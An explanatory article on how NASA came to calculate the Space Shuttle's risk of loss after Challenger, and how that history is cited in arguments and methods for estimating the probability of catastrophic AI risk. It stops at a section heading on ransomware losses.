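# NASA's move to calculated Shuttle risk as a precedent for putting numbers on AI risk

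## Where did the 1-in-100,000 figure come from, and what did Feynman find wrong with it?

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable American spacecraft that carried crews and cargo to orbit from 1981 to 2011. Its orbiter, which had three liquid-fuel engines, launched attached to a large fuel tank, and two solid rocket boosters added thrust for the first two minutes. On January 28, 1986, the Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it, and burned into the tank. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. One of its members, the Caltech physicist Richard Feynman, asked people at NASA, the US space agency, how likely such a loss had been. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 flights to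 1 in 100,000. NASA later learned to calculate the risk, and some people now cite that change as a precedent for asking AI developers to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

A method for calculating such a figure already existed. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is based on three questions, which Bedford and Cooke (2001) give in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Analysts answer these for each way a system can fail and combine the results into a total risk. They can estimate the Shuttle's risk without a record of many Shuttle losses, because they divide the vehicle into parts that engineers have tested often enough to know something about, then combine the estimates for those parts into one for the whole vehicle.

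One way of taking it apart is the fault tree, a diagram that breaks one unwanted event down into the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Take an invented rocket with two ways to fail: hot gas escapes through a joint, or the steering jams. The joint has two seals, and gas escapes only if both give way. Suppose the first seal fails on 1 flight in 50, and that when it does, the backup fails too 1 time in 20. "Both" means multiplying, so the joint fails on 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000 of flights. Suppose the steering jams on 1 flight in 500. "Either" means adding, so the rocket fails on 1/1,000 + 1/500 = 3/1,000 of flights, or about 1 in 330. (Adding double-counts the flight on which both things go wrong, but with numbers this small the error is negligible.)

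In the same example on a cold morning, both seals stiffen, and the backup fails in half the cases where the first seal fails. Even if the first seal fails no more often than before, the joint now fails on 1 flight in 100 and the rocket on 1 in 83. A backup is worth much less when the same cause can disable both parts. A National Academies review after Challenger gave a worked example that used the same two quantities, the chance of a first failure and the chance that the backup then fails too. The riskiest item in that example had a backup.

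### Why NASA had stopped calculating

During the Apollo program in the 1960s, General Electric prepared a full numerical assessment of the chance of successfully landing people on the Moon, and put it at less than 5 percent. NASA's administrator felt that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and disbanded the effort, according to Bedford and Cooke, who take the story from *The Space Shuttle* (1989), by Bell and Esch. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, gave Congress a similar account after the Challenger accident. The Los Angeles Times report *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* quotes his testimony that the Apollo results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study".

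The pessimism was at least partly a technical mistake. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that the analysts had dealt with their uncertainty by giving each subsystem a cautiously high failure rate instead of an average one. The effect of this caution compounds across subsystems. If a mission needs fifty things to work and each is 99 percent reliable, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. If the analysts cautiously assume 95 percent for each, the calculated chance of success falls to about 8 percent. The method looked foolish after Apollo landed six crews on the Moon.

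In 1969 a NASA group planning the Shuttle proposed that each mission have at least a 95 percent chance of completion and no more than a 1 percent chance of death or injury. NASA did not adopt these goals, saying that managers would take rough, subjective numbers as fact. That worry was fair, but Bedford and Cooke think the political danger of high risk estimates did more to end the work on numerical risk. NASA relied instead on engineering judgment and qualitative risk assessment, which ranks dangers using words or categories instead of probabilities. Its engineers kept a list of critical items, parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. By the time of the accident the list had 2,369 entries, and the engineers could not tell from it which ones should be funded first.

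### The Galileo studies

NASA had risk calculations for the Shuttle before Challenger. It planned to launch Galileo, a space probe with a plutonium power supply, from the Shuttle's cargo bay, and the White House wanted the odds of a nuclear accident before approving such flights. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, counts three risk studies done for this purpose.

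In the first study, the analysts found that the boosters were the greatest danger, with a launch failure record of about 1 in 40. NASA set the record aside and "decided to assume a failure probability of 1 in 1,000", or in some cases 1 in 10,000, calling this an engineering judgment. The Air Force objected to the "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction" and read the boosters' record as suggesting about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis, which assigned a probability of 1 in 100,000 to a booster failure, the kind that destroyed Challenger. Bedford and Cooke describe a 1983 study for the Air Force that estimated 1 in 35 per launch, which NASA's management also rejected in favor of 1 in 100,000.

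According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, NASA required the analysts to treat the opinions of its own experts as data, alongside the limited flight record. Those experts put a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 without any formal analysis. Using inputs like that, the analysts calculated a risk of one loss in several thousand flights for the whole Shuttle. Doing a PRA would therefore not have been enough to correct the managers, because a fault tree only multiplies and adds the probabilities its users put into it.

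A federal board, the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, disputed NASA's figure. It estimated the boosters' risk of failure at 1 in 1,000, based on 1,903 earlier launches of solid rockets. Even that was well below the failure rate in the raw record. The panel's Pentagon member testified that "we couldn't stretch the historical data" to reach NASA's number. The two sides were apparently still arguing when Challenger flew.

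### Appendix F

Feynman published his findings as an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, and began with the boosters. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 past flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Some of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for a mature rocket. With special care over parts and inspection, NASA might get below 1 in 100, but he thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Since the Shuttle had two boosters, its risk of a booster failure was double each of these rates.

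NASA officials answered that the record came from unmanned rockets. In a 1985 safety document for the plutonium launches, they had written that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman wondered whether this meant that the probability is close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also cited NASA's high rate of success with crews, but refused to use history to calculate a failure rate.

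The success rate could not have supported the 1-in-100,000 figure anyway. The Shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger without losing a crew. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 flights without a loss would still have been 79 percent. At 95 percent confidence, that record can't rule out a risk of 11 percent per flight. Showing that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence would take about 300,000 flights without a loss.

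If the risk is large, a short run of flights can reveal what engineers call precursors, which are partial failures or near misses that show how a disaster could happen. There had been several with the O-rings, which hot gas had eroded on earlier flights by different amounts at different joints, and nobody fully understood why. After flight 51-C, the deepest erosion was a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three."

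Feynman thought this was a misuse of the term "safety factor." If engineers build a bridge to carry three times its expected load, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor left, because the beam was not designed to crack at all. The O-rings likewise "were not designed to erode." NASA did have a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to data that ranged from half to twice the predicted values. Given that scatter alone, erosion on the next flight could easily have been twice what the model predicted. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, a later statistical analysis showed that the Shuttle's near misses before the Challenger accident could have indicated a much higher probability of failure.

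Feynman made his own estimate for the main engines from a few figures. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Despite this improvement, he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine fires for about 500 seconds per mission, so 250,000 seconds is 500 missions for a single engine, and one surprise in that time is a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The Shuttle had three engines, but it could contain some failures and could abort on two engines, so he kept 1 in 500 as the minimum risk for all three together. Known, unsolved problems added to that risk.

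Other people's estimates of the chance of engine failure varied widely. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, said 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300. NASA management said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100.

Feynman also found the standards slipping. Turbine blades in the engines had begun to crack, in one case by 1,375 seconds of running at full power. The original rule allowed a part to fly for half the time that test samples had survived, but the new limit for the blades was the full 1,375 seconds. He found no such slippage in the flight software, where a separate group tested the code as a hostile customer would.

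His conclusion was that the risk on each flight was "of the order of a percent", and he did not think anyone could easily be more precise. This was a judgment too. He built no fault tree, though his own inputs support it well enough: two boosters at an optimistic 1 in 100 each, plus 1 in 500 for the engines, make a little over 2 percent. (NASA's later calculations put the early flights nearer 1 in 10.)

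### One in 100,000 of what?

People used the same number for different things, but Feynman's introduction presents 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 as rival estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew. Most retellings do the same.

| Failure of | NASA's low figures | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| A booster | 1 in 100,000 (chief engineer; Johnson Space Center) | 1 in 35 (Air Force study); 1 in 1,000 (nuclear safety panel); 1 in 100 at best (Feynman) |
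| The main engines | 1 in 100,000 (management) | 1 in 10,000 (Rocketdyne); 1 in 300 (Marshall engineers); 1 or 2 in 100 (consultant) |
| The whole Shuttle | 1 in 100,000 (management, as Feynman reports it); 1 in several thousand (early risk studies) | about 1 in 100 (Feynman) |

The best-supported reading is that the figure applied to the boosters. Silveira told the House subcommittees, according to the Los Angeles Times, that one failure in 100,000 uses was a "design objective" for the boosters, which NASA reached by engineering judgment without calculation. So the figure began as a target, and people later quoted it as a finding. It can't have been right for the boosters, the engines and the whole vehicle at once, because two boosters and three engines at 1 in 100,000 each add up to 1 in 20,000, even without the heat shield. Paté-Cornell and Dillon recall that NASA people often quoted figures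 like this casually, for both subsystems and entire missions, so the origin probably can't be traced any further.

The famous gap was therefore a factor of a thousand or more for the boosters, but a factor in the tens for the whole vehicle, if we compare Feynman's 1 in 100 with the one in several thousand from the early risk studies.

The split between engineers and managers is also less clean than is usually told. Rocketdyne's engineers gave estimates far closer to management's than to those of Marshall's engineers. The Marshall sample was also tiny. Feynman (1987) recalled asking three engineers and one manager, Mr. Lovingood, to write down the probability that an engine failure would spoil a flight. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200 (the appendix has 1 in 300). Lovingood wrote "Cannot quantify" and described the studies and checks that determine reliability. When Feynman pressed him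 for a number, he put the chance of success at 100 percent, then added "minus epsilon", and then said epsilon was 1 in 100,000.

### Did the managers believe it?

In the appendix, Feynman offered two explanations for the figure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they and their engineers were hardly communicating. His 1987 account combined the two, suggesting that NASA needed a project to keep its people employed after the Moon landings, so its leaders exaggerated to Congress how cheaply and how often the Shuttle would fly, and then preferred not to hear from engineers who knew better. He admitted that many people had explained to him why this theory was wrong, but he couldn't remember their explanations.

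The sociologist Diane Vaughan came to a different view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). As Jones tells it, Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken rules under pressure, but found that they had followed them. She concluded that "it was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster." The Rogers Commission thought managers had decided to ignore a launch constraint, but they had formally waived it after a risk assessment. Each time the O-rings came back damaged and the crew came back safe, managers following the standard process classed the damage as an acceptable risk, until they saw erosion as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

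Lovingood's slip of paper fits Vaughan's account rather well, since he seems to have thought the procedures ensured reliability, so a number was irrelevant. The Galileo studies fit that account badly and look more like Feynman's first explanation, because analysts had shown NASA the booster record and the agency replaced it with a figure it preferred. Both explanations could be true of different people at NASA.

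Jones objects to Vaughan that the rules themselves may have been bad, which is hard to answer. The formal process required quantitative data to cancel a launch, and an engineer's concern was not enough. The night before the flight, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued that it was too cold for the O-rings. They had some scorched rubber as evidence but no probability to offer, and NASA had stopped producing such probabilities about twenty years earlier.

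## How did NASA come to calculate the Shuttle's risk, and why did early flights turn out near 1 in 10?

After the Challenger accident, NASA engineers first went through the Shuttle's parts again, which roughly doubled the list of critical items to 4,686, according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon. The longer list made it no easier to tell which items to fix first. In 1988 the National Research Council, which ran the National Academies' review, urged NASA to apply PRA to the Shuttle as soon as it could. The Council also wanted better failure databases and staff trained in statistics to use them.

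NASA began by paying for trial PRAs of two systems, one of them the auxiliary power units that drive the Shuttle's hydraulics. The analysts traced most of the risk to a few critical items and found several important routes to failure that NASA's earlier reviews had missed. They also found that a spare power unit adds risk as well as backup, because the units run on hydrazine, a fuel that can leak and burn. Another study, of the tiles that protect the orbiter's underside on re-entry, attributed 85 percent of the tile risk to 15 percent of the tiles, so inspectors knew which ones to check first. For the Galileo launch, NASA had to fund an independent PRA of the ascent, which produced a median estimate of 1 in 78 for the chance of a Shuttle failure.

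The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at NASA's progress eight years after the Council's advice. According to GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996), NASA still relied mainly on its engineers' judgment and had no strategy for when to use PRA, though a former head of safety had said he would develop one.

Officials told GAO that they lacked money and people with the right skills. Several said they were stretched just to run their programs, and a 1994 survey had found that most working-level engineers were unfamiliar with probabilistic methods. The data were also poor. Thousands of entries in one central database lacked important information. Some officials said their colleagues did not trust PRA because they did not understand it.

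NASA also argued that PRA suited other agencies better. Nuclear regulators had failure rates from hundreds of plants, while the Shuttle had far less data. A reactor accident also threatened enough people to justify years of expensive analysis, whereas NASA needed faster answers to most Shuttle questions. The point about time seems fair, but the point about data is weaker because PRA does not need a long record of the whole system.

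By then NASA had a PRA of a complete Shuttle mission, which a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, had finished in April 1995. In an internal survey, NASA's managers and engineers were generally positive about it, though some thought it used too much expert opinion and too little failure data. A senior official told them to feel free to use it as a "limited tool in the risk management tool box." Few of them could have used it, because the model had no instruction manual and ran on software that the contractor owned. Only one NASA employee had managed to use it on a NASA computer.

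In July 1996 NASA's administrator ordered an in-house model of the Shuttle's risk. When Paté-Cornell and Dillon described the model's software in 2001, it still could not build fault trees, so analysts had to do some of that work separately. NASA's analysts presented a full model of their own in 2006, twenty years after the Challenger accident.

### The official estimates

Over the same period, NASA gave several figures for the risk of loss of crew and vehicle, meaning the risk that a flight would destroy the Shuttle and kill its crew. In the table below, the 1995 figure is from GAO. The 1988, 1998 and early 2000s figures are from The New York Times' *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (2005), and the last two are from Hamlin, Canga and colleagues' *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*.

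| Date | Risk per flight | Who made the estimate | Mean or median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | about 1 in 50 | NASA officials | not stated |
| 1995 | 1 in 145 | Science Applications International Corporation | median |
| 1998 | 1 in 254 | NASA | not stated |
| Early 2000s | 1 in 123 | NASA | not stated |
| 2006 | 1 in 67 | NASA's PRA team | mean |
| 2009 | 1 in 85 | NASA's PRA team | mean |

The last column matters because a PRA gives a range of possible risks, and there is more than one way to summarize a range as a single number. Suppose analysts think a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 50, 1 in 150 or 1 in 450. The median is the middle value, 1 in 150. The mean is higher, about 1 in 104, because of the worst case. An astronaut should care about the mean, since it is the overall chance of dying on the next flight.

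Some of the movement in the table may therefore come from the choice of statistic. A chart in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) lists 1 in 234 for 1998, where The New York Times has 1 in 254. The chart also lists 1 in 131 for a PRA dated 1985, which could be the mean of the 1995 study with a mistyped year.

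But most of the changes in the estimates were too large for that. The New York Times credits the falling estimates of the 1990s partly to NASA's work on the Shuttle and partly to its returning confidence. The later rise came more from changes in what analysts knew and counted. In 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts, because foam from the fuel tank had punctured its wing during launch. In the 2006 model, the risk from debris hitting the heat shield during ascent was 1 in 250, about the same as NASA's 1998 estimate for the entire Shuttle. When NASA gave a rough figure of 1 in 100 in 2005, its spokesman said the estimate had risen "because we have a better understanding" of the craft.

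The improvement from 1 in 67 to 1 in 85 was mostly real. After Columbia, NASA reduced foam shedding and gave crews ways to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit or wait for rescue. Hamlin and colleagues estimate that these measures cut the risk from ascent debris by about 70 percent, to 1 in 840. NASA had made the main improvements before 2006, but that year's model did not include them.

### The 2009 model

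Almost 200 engineers, astronauts, instructors, analysts and managers had contributed to the model by 2009. It covers a typical flight of 11.4 days to the International Space Station, from liftoff until the wheels stop on the runway. It leaves out spacewalks, hazards from the cargo and most work on the ground.

The analysts divided the flight into ascent, orbit and entry, and drew event trees for them. An event tree is a diagram that traces how one initial event can end, depending on which later steps succeed or fail. Boyer (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, shows the Shuttle's tree for entry. It begins as the orbiter starts down and has a branch for each thing that must then work: the control jets, the heat shield, the structure, life support, the wing and tail surfaces, the landing gear and the rollout. A failure at any branch ends in loss of crew and vehicle. Fault trees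 supply the probability of each failure.

The numbers at the bottom of those fault trees came from NASA's failure reports, manufacturers, general reliability databases and expert opinion. For a valve or a pump, analysts could start with the usual failure rate for that type and adjust it as Shuttle data came in. They also allowed for shared causes, like the cold that stiffened both seals on the invented rocket. In Boyer's example, two valves each fail 1 time in 1,000. If about 5 percent of those failures have a shared cause, the chance of losing both valves rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 21,000.

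The analysts calculated a mean risk of 1 in 85, with a 5th percentile of 1 in 123 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 59. They gave a 90 percent probability that the true risk lay between those two percentiles, provided the model included the right scenarios.

Ten scenarios made up about 74 percent of the total. These were the largest:

| Scenario | Risk per flight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Micrometeoroids or orbital debris strike the orbiter | 1 in 277 | 31% |
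| A main engine fails catastrophically | 1 in 652 | 13% |
| Debris strikes the heat shield during ascent | 1 in 840 | 10% |
| The crew makes an error during entry | 1 in 1,220 | 7% |
| A solid rocket motor fails catastrophically | 1 in 1,530 | 6% |

The 1995 study considered micrometeoroid hits on the tiles but not on other systems. By 2009, micrometeoroid hits were the largest item in the calculated risk. The kind of failure that destroyed Challenger had dropped to fifth after NASA redesigned the booster joint.

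Hamlin and colleagues also separated the phase in which a fatal problem starts from the phase in which it destroys the vehicle. Only 14 percent of the risk came from problems that started during entry, but 53 percent came from problems that destroyed the vehicle during entry. For example, foam hit Columbia's wing at launch, and the crew died 16 days later. The delay gives a crew time to act, and the analysts judged that about 40 percent of the total risk came from problems that might be recoverable in orbit, a figure NASA could not have gotten from a critical items list.

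Hamlin and colleagues checked their estimate of 1 in 85 against the flight record. The Shuttle had been lost twice in 129 flights, or 1 in 65, which they thought agreed well with the estimate. It does agree, but the test is weak. If the risk had been 1 in 85 on every flight, the chance of exactly two losses would be about 25 percent. At 1 in 30 it would be 12 percent, and at the 1998 figure of 1 in 254 it would be 8 percent. The estimate also describes the Shuttle of 2009, while most of the 129 flights used earlier, more dangerous versions.

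NASA's managers first used the model to judge proposed upgrades, and later to support reviews of whether a Shuttle was ready to fly and decisions during flights, according to *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*. It also helped them decide whether to schedule a mission to the Hubble Space Telescope. A crew at Hubble could not reach the space station, where astronauts would otherwise wait for rescue if their heat shield was damaged.

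### Looking back at the early flights

As the Shuttle program was ending, Teri Hamlin of NASA's Johnson Space Center used the model to calculate the risk of earlier flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) picked flights at which NASA had changed the Shuttle's design or how it operated the Shuttle. For each one, Hamlin made a retrospective estimate, which applied what NASA had learned by the end of 30 years of flying to the Shuttle as it was at the time of the flight.

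Early Shuttle flights carried software errors that engineers found only later. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) describes a simulator session in September 1981 in which all four primary computers froze while a crew was practicing an emergency landing in Spain. The error responsible had been in the software on the first mission, five months earlier, though it would have mattered only if two engines had failed about a second apart. When Challenger was lost, the software still contained more than 300 errors that engineers would find over the next 25 years. Hamlin's analysis put the risk of a fatal software error during ascent at 1 in 600 for the first flight and 1 in 4,400 for one of the last.

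The newspaper Florida Today reported the overall results in February 2011, in an article excerpted in Pearlman (2011), *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*. The risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, ending with Challenger's final flight. By 2011 it had fallen to 1 in 90.

Orr, however, cites Hamlin's paper for a risk of 1 in 12 on the first flight, whereas the press figure was 1 in 9 for the first nine flights as a group. Ejection seats probably explain part of the difference. The first four flights had crews of two with ejection seats, and the first-flight scenarios that Orr quotes from the paper count a loss only if the seats also fail to save the crew. But the seats can't explain all of it, because Hamlin's chart, which Benjamin and colleagues reproduce, apparently goes from 1 in 12 to 1 in 10, and no average of those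 two risks could be as high as 1 in 9. Hamlin may have revised the figures between the February news report and the September conference where the paper appeared. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, and "near 1 in 10" is a fair summary of both versions.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps, rather than falling steadily with experience as engineers often expect of a new machine, and that it hardly improved during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main sources of danger. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 percent, which would lower it from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 17. By this reckoning, even the 1 in 50 that NASA officials gave in 1988 was optimistic.

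The risk could also go up. In the late 1990s, a federal directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply the tank's foam, and far more debris began to strike the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues say this raised the total risk by about 80 percent. The increase came at about the time of NASA's most optimistic PRA estimate, 1 in 254. The changes after Columbia then reduced the risk by about 35 percent.

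John Shannon, the Shuttle program manager, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. NASA probably could not have known then that it was around 1 in 10, but the booster record was already enough to rule out 1 in 100,000.

### What one loss in 25 flights can show

The flight record up to Challenger gives a simple way to compare the three figures. If every flight had the same risk of loss, *p*, the chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights would be 25 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^24, since any of the 25 flights could be the one that fails and the other 24 must succeed.

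| Risk per flight | Chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | about 0.00025 |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 0.196 |
| 1 in 10 (retrospective estimate) | 0.199 |

The loss of Challenger was nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' risk estimate as under management's. Someone who had been 99 percent sure that management was right, and had given the engineers' estimate the other 1 percent, should have been only about 11 percent sure of management's estimate after the accident.

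The same record is almost no help in judging whether the engineers' estimate or the retrospective one was closer, because one loss in 25 flights would not be surprising under either. The formula gives its highest value, 0.375, at a risk of 1 in 25, which lies between the two estimates. At 1 in 100, 25 flights should produce only a quarter of a loss on average, so losing Challenger was bad luck. Under Hamlin's figures, nine flights at 1 in 9 and sixteen at 1 in 10 should produce 2.6 losses, so NASA was lucky to have only one.

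Later flights also don't show whether the risk was a steady 1 in 100 or started near 1 in 10 and fell. Only two losses in the Shuttle's 135 flights would be very unlikely if the risk had stayed at 1 in 10, but in Hamlin's analysis the risk fell after each accident. Choosing between the two accounts therefore depends on the engineering inside the model.

Hamlin's retrospective analysis rates the early boosters and early foam as very dangerous partly because NASA had seen a booster destroy Challenger and foam destroy Columbia. The resulting estimate may well be the best available account of the risk the crews faced, but it can't serve as an independent test of PRA, because the analysts knew the outcomes when they built the model. Benjamin and colleagues removed the accidents' lessons and estimated that a detailed PRA done just before Challenger's last flight would have put the risk at roughly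 1 in 50, about a fifth of the retrospective estimate.

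## How is NASA's experience used to argue for numbers on AI risk?

The argument that AI developers should follow NASA's example has five steps:

1. NASA described the Shuttle's dangers in confident words, while people working on it put the chance of disaster anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.
2. That disagreement became plain when Feynman asked for numbers.
3. Once NASA calculated the risk in a structured way, its engineers could see which dangers contributed most.
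4. AI developers now describe the risk of catastrophe in words and categories, as NASA did.
5. Therefore they should estimate its probability and publish the result.

The Shuttle's history supports the claims about NASA, except that asking for numbers did not always help, as the Galileo studies showed.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, which sets out what the company will do if tests show that a model has reached some threshold of dangerous ability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that these thresholds apply to what a model can do and not to the risk. The developers' numbers are therefore mostly test scores. A score on a hacking test doesn't measure how many criminals would use the model, how often they would attack or how much damage they would do. NASA's critical items list had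 a similar gap, since it gave no probabilities.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* in December 2025. In it, Joe Rogero, who assessed industrial risks at ExxonMobil before turning to AI, looked for a published estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards, and knew of no major AI lab that had released one. Several heads of labs have publicly stated or implied odds, but these are personal guesses rather than company risk assessments.

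### What people take from the Shuttle

The five steps combine arguments from several people, each of whom uses only part of the case. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price uses the warnings about the O-rings. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who argued against the launch, had predicted a catastrophe in a memo six months earlier. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the engineers' recommendation not to launch, and Thiokol's managers overruled them.

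Price wrote this in reply to a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. The reply rests on the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price takes a rough standard from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or a risk of around 1 in 10 million per flight. Price calls this a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. Even that bound seems too lenient, because a 1-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people means an expected loss of 800 lives, compared with 0.07 for a Shuttle flight with seven aboard and a 1-in-100 risk.

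Price quotes Feynman's two figures and describes 1 in 100,000 as the risk that NASA's management "aimed for", which fits the evidence that it began as a target. But Price's conclusion is about the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger has to be extremely sure, because a mistake would be so harmful, whereas someone who wants it taken seriously has to show only that the chance isn't tiny. Showing that doesn't require a fault tree, and Price doesn't ask developers to build one.

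Rogero's use of NASA is more numerical. Engineers in mature industries compare each danger with a risk threshold, a stated probability of a given harm above which an activity should not go ahead. Rogero sets AI beside several such limits:

| Activity | Harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Running a refinery | one death | 1 in 10,000 a year (roughly the most that companies routinely accept from one source) |
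| Crewed spaceflight | loss of the crew | 1 in 270 per mission (NASA's limit) |
| Building the atomic bomb | end of life on Earth | 3 in 1,000,000 (the physicist Arthur Compton's personal limit) |
| Advanced AI | human extinction | 5 to 10 percent (median of a 2023 survey of AI experts) |

Five percent is about 13 times NASA's limit, and the outcome would be far worse. Astronauts also know the odds and choose to fly. The Shuttle would have failed this limit too, since its risk was still about 1 in 90 at the end of the program.

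Rogero acknowledges that the rows don't measure quite the same thing. The AI figure covers a whole field over an unstated period, rather than one project for one year, and it leaves out the benefits. But even if the experts' estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be about 17 times Compton's limit.

Neither Price nor Rogero mentions the retrospective estimate of 1 in 10 or describes how NASA came to adopt PRA. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) uses the Challenger accident to draw a lesson about organizations, not about numbers. People who propose actual methods for AI tend to cite aerospace in general. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) says that PRA gained prominence during the Apollo program. This overstates PRA's role in Apollo, because the program's managers discarded the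 study.

### How assessors would make the numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues have turned PRA into a procedure for general-purpose AI systems, called PRA for AI. Assessors start with four types of aspect: what the system can do, such as planning (capabilities); what it knows, for example about cybersecurity (domain knowledge); the connections and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access (affordances); and the areas of life where it could do harm (impact domains). For each aspect, they ask what would become possible if it were as strong as it could plausibly get and everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from a system that succeeds at something dangerous and from one that fails at its job. In a deeper assessment, they also look at pairs of aspects, since a system that knows about hacking is more worrying if it also has privileged access to a network.

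The assessors then trace pathways from these aspects to harm. They can work forward, as in an event tree, or backward from the harm, as in a fault tree. In one of the paper's examples, a system's advanced reasoning leads to the exploitation of a security flaw, which disrupts critical infrastructure and so harms society.

Assessors estimate a pathway's probability by multiplying the chances of its steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened. As an invented example, suppose a system has a 1 in 2 chance of being able to find such flaws, there is then a 1 in 10 chance that somebody uses it against a power grid, and such an attack has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a blackout that kills several thousand people. The pathway's probability is 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 200, which the assessors record as a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. They also choose one of six severity levels, which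 run from at least one death to at least 500 million. Several thousand deaths is level 3, and a lookup table converts the probability band and severity level into a risk level of 5 on a scale from 0 to 9.

The results go onto a report card, which shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the whole system. A log records the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind every scenario. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they enter the highest estimate.

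NASA's analysts added the scenarios in their PRA together to reach 1 in 85. The AI report card does not combine pathways this way, so ten separate pathways at 1 in 200 would get the same level as one, although together they would come to about 1 in 20. A developer could complete the whole workbook and still have no overall probability of catastrophe to publish. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this design because they think exact probabilities would give false precision where data are so scarce, and they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their workbook was still an early version in its first user tests.

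Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the AI risk management organization SaferAI, argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers should build scenarios and estimates together. Decision-makers need estimates to compare the dangers in a set of scenarios, and estimates made without scenarios can miss how those dangers depend on each other. Their example is an AI system that detects phishing, or fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords. Analysts who treat every attack as independent will underestimate the risk, because attackers learn from their first hundred failures. This is much like treating the Shuttle's two rubber seals as independent on a cold morning, when the cold could impair both.

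Touzet and colleagues also distinguish risk modeling from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Someone writing a safety case looks for evidence to support the claim of safety, and so has less reason to map out every way the system could fail. A risk model can supply some of that evidence, but they don't think a safety case can replace a risk model.

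Their precedents are nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, so their case doesn't depend on the Shuttle. They suggest one arrangement in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with risk thresholds. Aviation already has very strict thresholds. Murray and colleagues cite the US rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years of continuous flying). But all five industries also require firm guarantees against certain failures, whatever their probability. Touzet and colleagues say that AI developers can't yet give strong guarantees of this kind because they don't understand the inner workings of their models well enough.

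According to Touzet and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks, including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their definition of risk modeling allows descriptive categories where numbers aren't feasible, so a duty to model risks doesn't necessarily require companies to calculate probabilities, let alone publish them.

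### From a ransomware attack to a yearly loss

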